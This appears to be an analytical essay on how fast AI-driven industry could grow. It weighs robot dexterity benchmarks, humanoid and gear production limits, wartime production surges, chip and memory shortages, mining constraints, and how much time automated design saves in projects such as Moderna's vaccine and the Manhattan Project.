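Astra's attempts cost about $9,900 in total at list prices, or roughly $620 per success, and each typically took half an hour. An American manual worker earns about $20 an hour.

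The simulation paused while the model computed its next action, which made the test easier than real work, where a rolling bottle would keep moving. But Yang and colleagues gave each model only one try at each task and turned off a feature that would have let it write a fast control program to run between decisions. They also haven't shown that every task is possible with the controls provided. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do with a fast controller like π0.7's action expert.

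### Faster progress in software than in driving

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared rates of AI progress across several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast.

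The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Over five years, that rate would multiply the horizon by 8, whereas doubling every four months would multiply it by about 33,000.

The driving data are rough because they come from drivers' reports of how far they travelled before having to take over, and people may use the software mainly on easy roads. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need. The comparison has no trend for robots that handle objects.

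A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for most factories. If failures occur at a constant rate, as METR assumes for Tesla, a robot with a one-hour horizon could work for only about five seconds with 99.9 per cent reliability. Extending that to an hour would take between nine and ten doublings, or about three years at the four-month pace and almost sixteen at Tesla's. A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes could reach an hour sooner.

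Newer evidence has not settled how fast robots are improving. METR still expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several factors of ten, according to a September 2026 copy of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Two recent results on RoboCasa365 are too few to establish a trend: *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* raised the best reported score from about 47 to 57 per cent in July 2026, and *World Dreamer v5-lite* reported 58 per cent in October.

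### How much of heavy industry needs hands

Robots may not need to do everything workers do. In a later part of his series on the industrial explosion, Binder asks which jobs an economy would need if it mainly built more factories, machines and power stations. It would need welders, machinists, builders and electricians, but few waiters or lawyers. He divides these jobs into tasks using an American government database of occupations. Manual work makes up 33 per cent of the total, and the last three rows below divide that share according to his breakdown.

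| Type of work | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible remotely | about 53% |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% |
| Inspecting things and reading instruments | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | 16.5% |
| Manual work outdoors | 10.5% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | 6% |

An AI that could do all remote work could take over the first group without a body. Binder expects it to operate machines through added sensors and controls, and to do most inspection with fixed cameras or cheap drones. That would leave about a third of the work for robots with arms and hands. Half of that third is in factories, where owners can control the surroundings.

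The shares are probably less precise than they look. Binder appears to weight each task by how many people do it, not by how long they spend on it. A welder reads drawings and fills in forms, but spends most of the day welding. Weighting by hours could make the manual share considerably larger.

Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect the electrical parts of a car, show another problem with the categories. People still do most of the assembly by hand, even though factory work should be the easiest kind of manual work to automate. Machines can cut, strip, join and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because each cable bends differently and almost every harness has its own design. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. Binder accepts that harness assembly is an exception.

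Robots may be getting better at some manual tasks. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. But the robots repeat the same few connections. At that rate, a robot making 200 connections would get them all right only 13 per cent of the time, so it would have to find and fix its own mistakes.

Repair work alternates between thinking and handling. Finding out why a pump has stopped is mostly thinking, and an AI could do that well. But a mechanic often has to remove a cover, feel for play in a bearing and reach behind a pipe before the cause is clear, so an AI without good hands would still need a person there. Connecting cables inside an ordinary computer case involves the same cramped, half-hidden work, and Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted the full task.

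Owners could avoid much of this by changing the equipment. A technician can swap a whole faulty unit and send it to a workshop, as airlines and data centres already do. New machines could have connectors that guide themselves into place, as equipment on the seabed does. That helps much less in old plants than in new ones.

Binder guesses that current robots couldn't do a few per cent of the work, even with AGI controlling them, and expects people to keep doing it. If people did 3 per cent of the work, the present workforce could support an industry about 33 times as large. That is only about five doublings, which would take five years if industry doubled every year. Growth could continue for longer if workers moved from other jobs and AI directed them.

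### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are teaching robots dexterity with the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Video captures none of this, and remotely operated robots record only a crude version of it.

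Brooks argues that AI mastered speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and which features mattered. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades working out how much of a voice signal they could discard while keeping it intelligible. Nobody has done this for touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but that doesn't affect the argument about data.

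His most vivid evidence is a laboratory film of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long, but she still lights one. Slowness matters less for a robot that works day and night.

Binder similarly replies that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two stiff fingers on a cable, farm, weld and work on building sites. Most of the tasks in public collections of robot demonstrations also use grippers much simpler than a hand. This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot when a human brain controls them. But hook users still feel the pull of the cable against their bodies and know from long experience how objects behave, so the example doesn't show that a robot could learn the same skills from video.

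Brooks's essay cited Holson's "Robot Olympics", a list of 15 household challenges, as examples of what humanoids could not do. By December 2025, three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with cameras and simple grippers, including turning a key, which Holson had called extremely hard without force sensing. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that such skills require touch. But his objection that robots learn one task without generalising still holds for many of the challenges. The robot failed about half the time, and Rivière and Denain found no evidence that it could open any other lock. Holson has since published a harder list.

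Touch probably matters most for parts a robot can't see, such as a bolt behind a flange or a plug inside a cabinet. Binder agrees that work on such parts may take longest to automate.

### Factories that don't copy human workers

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the debate about humanoids overlooks how factories work. Machines that each make one movement already do most of the work in mass production. A biscuit factory, for example, has one machine to cut the dough and another to seal the packets. In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler expects AI to extend this approach by designing many more specialised machines.

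He gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 movements to make. A general-purpose robot does them one after another. A chain of 1,000 simple devices does them all at once on different items, so a finished product comes off the end after every movement. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain costs as much as ten robots and produces as much as 10,000 robots.

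The figures are illustrative. The chain is worth building only if it runs nearly all the time, and it would be useless for one-off repairs or for a product that changes every week. People or versatile robots would have to assemble the chain and clear its jams. Drexler accepts that these jobs are among the hardest to automate, but says they make up a small part of the work.

If he is right, the capability gap matters less than it seems, because an AI confined to a computer could increase factory output by designing machines that need no dexterity, and people could assemble them. But his approach offers little help with outdoor construction or old equipment, where tasks come in no fixed order.

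### How to tell whether AGI would bring capable robots

People already fly drones and control robot arms remotely, and Binder concludes from this that AGI could operate robots too. If an AI must be able to do those remote jobs to count as AGI, his conclusion is true by definition, and hard problems in robot control would only delay AGI. It is more useful to ask whether an AI that can do nearly all office work would soon learn to operate robots well.

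*RobotWorld* offers some support for his view. Astra and Opus 5.5, the strongest general models tested, did far better than the other three. But their developers may have trained them more on robot tasks. And although both can write complex software, they still failed more than four fifths of the tests.

A better test would give an AI and a skilled human operator the same robot, cameras and controls, and have them work on real equipment that neither had seen before. Outside testers would choose the jobs, such as laying out an unfamiliar wire harness or replacing a pump seal. The test would not be paused while the AI was thinking. The testers would need hundreds of attempts to measure the success rate, and thousands to show factory-level reliability.

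If new general models soon matched the human operators without months of practice on each job, Binder would probably be right that capable robots will soon follow AGI. If several generations of models took over most office work but still failed at jobs that people could do through the same controls, robot control would be a separate problem, and the capability gap could last for many years.

If the human operators also fail, better AI control alone would probably not be enough. Developers would need better hands and touch sensors, as Brooks expects, or equipment that robots can handle without them.

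## How fast can robots, factories and chips be built?

Even after a laboratory demonstrates a robot that can do most manual work, companies will still need time to build such robots in large numbers. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière estimated how fast companies could do this if ordinary managers and workers ran the factories and robots did not yet help build more robots. Their estimate therefore covers the years before Binder's yearly doubling could begin.

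### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because customers already use four-legged robots for inspection and security work. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, a figure they call highly speculative.

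So far, humanoids have stayed close to that trend. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research counts reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, a doubling time of just under seven months.

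AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, had made 5,000 by the end of 2025 and made the next 5,000 in about three months (Liao, *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*, 2026). By September 2026 it had made 20,000 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

Few of these robots do industrial work. More than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data collection, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. The shipments show that companies can assemble humanoids quickly, but they don't show that factories want them yet.

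Market researchers expect growth to slow. According to GDN Online (2026), Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030. That implies doubling about every 16 months. Omdia thinks output could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). A sudden leap in what robots can do would make both forecasts too low.

### Factories and gears

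A new robot factory in China takes six to nine months at best, and usually 10 to 12. Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Binder's figure of 168 days for the plant appears to count only working days. Western companies could avoid the usual wait of two years or more by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

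Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Companies would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which is not many for a world industry. The floor-space estimate assumes that a plant owned by Agility Robotics, an American company, will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The plant now makes 500 a year at most, and at that rate ten million robots would need 1.4 billion square feet.

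The supply of gears would limit output sooner than the supply of buildings. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each main joint of a humanoid needs a set of precision gears, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. The table shows how many humanoids a year the world could build with its current output of each part.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gears, for joints that carry weight | 500,000 |
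| Cycloidal gears, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Manufacturers make about three million suitable planetary gears a year, and a humanoid uses six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The real limit is lower because other machines need the same gears, and it would fall further if robots had better hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motors in each hand, and if most companies copied that design, each robot might need three times as many gears. There are enough cameras, batteries and wiring for far more robots than the gears allow.

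In 2025 the limit was about 30 times the number of humanoids made. It is now about nine times, and at the present rate of growth humanoid makers would reach it in 2028. Few machine shops can make such precise gears cheaply, and Japanese and German companies have long dominated the business, according to a16z's *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*. But gear makers are expanding too. The work doesn't require dust-free rooms, and Chinese competitors are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think strong demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

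### Evidence from wars

Denain and Rivière also looked at six products for which demand suddenly rose. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the rise, and the ratio of the two factors. The last column applies that ratio to their scenario for humanoids, in which output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, then accelerates for three years.

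| Product | Before | After | Ratio | Humanoids a year by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 36 million |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 17 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 10 million |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 322 million |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 5 million |
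| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 million |

Without any acceleration, output would reach 3.2 million.

Denain and Rivière write in their summary that shocks sped up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". This range excludes rubber and drones, which have the highest and lowest ratios. The other four cases give about 10 to 36 million humanoids a year, close to their range of 10 to 30 million. All six cases give 5 to 320 million, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

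Synthetic rubber may be the closest match for humanoid robots, because that industry also started from almost nothing. Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in early 1942. The American government then paid for 51 factories, and annual output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Chemists already knew how to make it, and companies agreed to share their patents. A rubber plant is also simpler to supply than a robot factory, because it turns a few chemicals into one product.

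In the table, drone output multiplies by 1.32 a year, a rate at which tenfold growth takes more than eight years. Yet Denain and Rivière also report that production of these drones went from small workshops to more than two million a year during the war. The table probably shows slower growth because its drone row includes other kinds of drones. Ukrainian workshops could expand so fast because Chinese factories already made motors, frames and electronics for hobby drones in huge numbers, but makers of humanoid robots have no comparable supply of gears.

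The two omitted cases may suggest that a new product can grow much faster than 2.2 times its old rate when its parts or ingredients are easy to get. The narrower range is a better guide to robot arms, which factories have made for decades.

Growth also slowed as production increased. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. The annual multiplier fell from 3.2 to 2.5, 1.8 and then 1.1, although the later aircraft were heavier on average. The table applies one multiplier for three years, so its estimates could easily be too high.

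### From groundbreaking to full output at Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan shows how a factory can finish its first product long before it reaches full output. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited a factory in San Diego where workers built B-24 bombers largely by hand. He proposed building one an hour on an assembly line. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and completed its first bomber there 17 months later, in September 1942.

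By the end of that year the plant had made only 56 bombers. Ford had to recruit tens of thousands of workers to a rural area with little housing, and many soon left. It had also invested in hard steel dies, which stamp out identical parts quickly but are expensive to change. The Army Air Forces kept changing the bomber as they learned from combat, so Ford had to keep remaking its tools.

Output rose after Ford moved some of the work to other plants and the military agreed to make many of the changes elsewhere after the bombers left the line. Willow Run produced more than 300 bombers a month by the end of 1943. Production peaked at 428, roughly the promised one an hour, in August 1944, 40 months after groundbreaking and 23 months after the first bomber.

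Robots need no housing, so using them would have removed one of Ford's problems. Design changes could be a bigger problem for humanoids than for bombers, because humanoid makers bring out new models so often. A company can build a flexible factory that copes with changes but makes each robot slowly, or a specialised one that may soon be out of date.

### The range for 2030

Denain and Rivière used the limits on factories and gears to estimate production at the end of 2030. They assume that demand surges at the end of 2027, so companies spend much of 2028 building factories and have only about two years of rapid growth. The table gives their estimates as yearly rates.

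| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Binder assumes that each humanoid would work day and night and replace four people. Ten million of them would then do the work of 40 million people, about 1 per cent of the world's workforce. At that rate companies would need many decades to replace most manual workers, so the effect on the whole economy depends on whether humanoid production keeps growing after 2030.

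### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates a much higher figure of about a billion robots a year, which the world could reach, perhaps within five years, by converting its car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, or 135 billion kg of cars if each weighs 1,500 kg. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that converted factories would produce half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars. That comes to about 840 million robots a year.

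Todd also thinks robots would be cheap enough to sell in such numbers. A humanoid costs about $100,000 when companies make 10,000 a year. If each doubling of output cut the cost by a fifth, ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000. A humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, so he thinks the cost might eventually fall to $2,000, including something extra for its precise parts.

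Weight is a poor measure of what a car factory can make. Much of a car's weight is sheet steel, which presses can shape in seconds, whereas a humanoid is hard to make mostly because of its joints. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many planetary gears as manufacturers now produce. One reader of Todd's post objects that a car factory depends on a region of suppliers, and that workers still assemble and calibrate comparably precise machines by hand. He thinks robots would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production.

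Estimates based on floor space are lower. Denain and Rivière put output at about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 cars. If that is right, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure, and would end car production. Experienced manufacturers might fit more production into the same space, because humanoids are smaller than cars.

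Todd accepts that parts might be a bottleneck and that production could take much longer to grow. He calculates that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. He guesses that very capable AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as any in the past, but he gives no evidence for those numbers.

### Data centres and the limits of money

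The rush to build AI data centres shows how far money can shorten physical delays today. After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times. In a March interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that $600 billion, an earlier forecast, would pay for close to 50 gigawatts of computing at rental prices, far more than the companies were adding. Part of their money pays for land, buildings and power equipment that they will use only in later years.

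Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that the main shortage keeps changing, according to notes by 2ooks, *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*. In 2023 it was advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit. Electricity and data-centre buildings followed in 2024 and 2025, then memory and processors from 2026. Other data suggest that these periods overlapped. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production.

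Companies have found ways to deal with the shortage of electricity. In 2025, large power transformers took about two and a half years to arrive, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, and late that year the manufacturer GE Vernova had sold nearly all the gas turbines it could make through 2028. Grid connections often take longer. But smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells can generate power on site, usually at a higher cost. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in an empty appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days and ran some of them on mobile gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Dylan Patel therefore considers power a solvable problem.

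Memory chips have no such substitute. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and all have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, and for the machines in them. According to upcurious's *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, another of the three, Micron, blames the shortage partly on a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and on the time it takes to build them.

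Omdia expects the shortages to last until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). It also expects the chip industry's revenue to grow by 94 per cent in 2026, mostly because of memory. Much of that growth comes from higher prices rather than more memory sold. Contract prices for ordinary memory had already risen by 40 to 70 per cent.

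Chipmakers could have built more factories earlier, but they had reason to be careful. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, analyst Stacy Rasgon says chipmakers are too far from the final customers to see real demand clearly. When chips are scarce, customers tend to order more than they need, which makes demand even harder to judge. Intel had been scrapping older machines for a fraction of their cost before it ran short of capacity.

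Even with these shortages, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, Epoch AI reported in November 2026. That is close to the 2.8 times a year for American fighter planes, though part of the growth came from better chips rather than more chips. This growth is fast by the standards of heavy industry. Buyers achieved it mainly by paying for expensive substitutes and for capacity that would have gone to other customers, but they could not buy cleanrooms that nobody had started to build.

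### The dispute over advanced chips

The most specialised machines in chip production use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. It produces about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030, according to 2ooks's notes in *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 machines. The roughly 700 machines in existence by 2030 could therefore make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and only if they made no chips for phones or ordinary computers. Dylan Patel considers this the ultimate limit, according to the same notes.

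In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States estimates that production capacity for advanced chips is growing by 14 per cent a year, and that AGI with capable humanoid robots would raise this to only 16.8 to 18.2 per cent. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of just over five.

He gives several reasons. A new chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Assembling and setting up an EUV machine takes seven to nine months, and ASML's suppliers need time to expand too. A wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350. Engineers have to make real wafers, study the faults and try again, which usually takes one to two years for the most advanced chips.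 AI could analyse each batch much faster but could not make the next batch arrive sooner. Humanoids would help little, because machines already do almost everything in these factories except repairs.

This is a good account of the delays, but he admits that the growth figures are a guess. They also cover only the first two or three years after AGI arrives. A factory that takes two to four years to build would hardly have opened by then, so choosing such a short period almost guarantees a small effect. Growth in years five to ten could be much faster if companies started many factories at once. AI companies could also take over capacity that now makes other chips. They used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production in 2025, so in principle they could have had eight times as many processors without any new factories, provided they could also get enough memory.

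Binder has replied to critics that chips make up only a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so such an economy could afford to build far more chip factories than it needs at first. His critics answer that ASML's suppliers might be unable to double output every year, however much anyone paid them.

How serious this would be depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. The server that Binder expects to replace about 130 people uses about 12 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of these servers could replace about 11 million. If AI got a quarter of the 200 gigawatts a year that EUV machines could support by 2030, the new chips could do the work of about 540 million more people every year, and the shortage would be of robots rather than chips. But if replacing a person takes 100 times as much computing, which is the top of the plausible range, the same chips would replace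 only about five million people a year, too few to run even the ten million humanoids in Denain and Rivière's plausible range.

### Mines

Robots and factories also need metal, and miners have already used much of the richest ore. Binder estimated how much more equipment mining would need in a larger economy. Copper ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent today. Each time that percentage halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have mined so far.

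| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Equipment per tonne of copper | Equipment per tonne of nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | about 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 | perhaps under 4 |

Poorer metal ores would have only a small effect on growth, because mining needs only about 4 per cent of the economy's investment. Binder calculates that they would lower the growth rate at emergency use by about 0.02, which adds roughly a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Iron, the most important metal for industry, is abundant. Copper would become a serious problem if the copper content of ore fell below about 0.1 per cent, where the atoms are scattered through ordinary rock and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with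 plentiful aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

Oil would run short sooner. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion, and that an economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion. These figures rest on a rough guess that about a third of all oil went into making today's buildings and machines. Even if the true share were half as large, an economy that doubled every year would have only a few years to switch to other energy sources.

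Critics of rapid growth worry more about how long it takes to open a mine. Companies typically need over a decade to find and assess a deposit, then almost two years to plan the mine and get permits, and more than two and a half years to build it. If robot factories doubled every year, they would apparently run out of metal long before the first new mines opened.

The usual reply is that companies can start many mines at once. Suppose a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year. In three years the economy will need eight times as much metal, so companies must start enough mines now to meet that demand, and twice as many the following year. The delay then makes mining more expensive without slowing growth. If builders spread the cost of each mine evenly over the three years, mining would take about 12 per cent of all investment instead of 4. Companies also know of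 many undeveloped deposits, so at first they could skip much of the decade of exploration.

This reply works better for later rounds of growth than for the first, because nobody will have started the extra mines three years before the boom. Until those mines open, industry would depend on running existing ones harder, recycling scrap and taking metal from other uses. Somebody also has to pay for the mines in advance. In 2025, memory makers hesitated to build even though customers wanted more chips than they could produce. A mining company would have to invest in eight times today's output before most of the robot factories that needed the metal existed, and it would probably go bankrupt if the boom stopped after the first doubling.

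## How much time does automated design save?

An AI that planned a copper mine in an afternoon would save some of the two years that companies spend on plans and permits, but none of the two and a half years of construction. In most projects, the saving also depends on how many times engineers must build and test a design before it works.

### The design-share formula

Instant design makes a project 1/(1 − d) times as fast, where d is design's share of the time. If AI only makes design k times as fast, and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes

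1/((1 − d) + d/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, because Gene Amdahl used the same reasoning in 1967 to argue that extra processors help little when part of a program has to run in sequence.

Suppose a ten-year project includes three years of design. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the design takes 0.3 years and the whole project takes 7.3, which makes the project about 1.4 times as fast. Instant design would save less than four more months. After that, better AI would help only by shortening the other seven years.

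Automated design could shorten the other seven years by reducing the number of prototypes needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those years consist of four 15-month rounds of building and testing prototypes, and two years to build a factory.

| Time spent on design | Rounds of prototypes | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 10 years | – |
| 0.3 years | 4 | 7.3 years | 1.4 times |
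| none | 4 | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 years | 2 | 4.8 years | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 years | 1 | 3.6 years | 2.8 times |

The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If builders start on the factory while engineers are still designing the product, faster design may save no time.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Design took up a very small share of the time spent developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. China released the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and American government scientists settled the vaccine's design, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. The table adds the later trial dates from *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* and *SARS-CoV-2*, and the date of the American authorisation.

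| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since final design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Final design | 0 |
| 7 February | First batch for trials | 25 |
| 24 February | Batch ships after quality tests | 42 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 trial begins, with 600 volunteers | 137 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 trial begins, with a target of 30,000 | 196 |
| 18 December | Emergency authorisation | 340 |

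Design took two of the 342 days from sequence to authorisation, so instant design would have made the process 0.6 per cent faster.

Two days understates the work behind the design, though, because earlier experiments had already settled most of the choices. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) shows that the company used the same chemical building blocks, fatty coating and manufacturing process as in its vaccines against other viruses. It had tested several of those vaccines in people by 2019, according to a timeline from Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna. Scientists had also learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape.

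From March, the trials determined how quickly the vaccine could progress. Before Phase 3 could start, Moderna needed Phase 1 results from after the second dose, a safety report from Phase 2 and evidence from animals, according to slides that Moderna (2020) prepared for a government committee. Phase 3 volunteers received two injections 28 days apart. Researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers caught COVID-19 to compare the vaccine with a placebo. A larger trial reaches that point sooner, but volunteers still have to wait 28 days between injections.

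Public funding let some of the steps overlap. The American government offered up to $955 million for development and testing, and in August 2020 it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Moderna could therefore manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, even though most of them would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

### The Manhattan Project

Design was also a small part of the cost of the first atomic bombs. The table uses the breakdown in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), which matches the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

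| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy-water plants | $64 million | 3% |

Los Alamos and the other research accounted for less than 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Almost three quarters of the money went on building facilities rather than running them. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks that Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never started an industrial programme, and that gaps in its physics mattered much less.

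A stage's share of a project's cost can differ greatly from its share of the time. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943, after construction at Oak Ridge had begun. Its scientists finished designing the uranium bomb months before Oak Ridge had enriched enough uranium, so a faster design would not have produced that bomb any sooner.

The plutonium bomb was different, because design and production were both close to limiting how soon it was ready. In 1944, tests on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it would not work in the simple design, which fired one piece of metal into another. Los Alamos had to develop a much more difficult design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. It tested this design in July 1945, at about the time Hanford had made enough plutonium for several bombs.

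Better knowledge might have saved more on the plants than on the bomb. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work, so the government built plants for three, two of which cost about $500 million each. It also built heavy-water plants as a backup for Hanford and hardly used them. An AI that identified the best enrichment method in 1942 might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. But the choice depended on the behavior of materials that people had barely begun to make, and the three enrichment plants ended up working in series.

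### Chip design

Much more of the work of developing a new computer chip is done on computers, so AI can save more time. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had checked that the simplified version still gave correct results and put it into a forthcoming Google chip. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word description into the full layout of a simple processor in 12 hours.

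Verkor estimated the processor's performance in simulation and compared it to that of a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The processor's layout follows rules that academics wrote for an imaginary manufacturing process, so no factory could make it as it stands. The result shows that AI can take a small design through every stage, but nobody has tested a physical chip.

An older claim has had more outside scrutiny. In 2021 Google said that its AlphaChip system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the work and found that older methods did as well or better. Google replied that the team had skipped AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Google has made several generations of AI chips with these layouts, which shows that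 the layouts work but not whether a good conventional program would have been slower or worse.

Once a chip is designed, a factory takes months to make samples, which engineers then test. Faults are common. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, only 14 per cent of chip projects had succeeded with their first samples.

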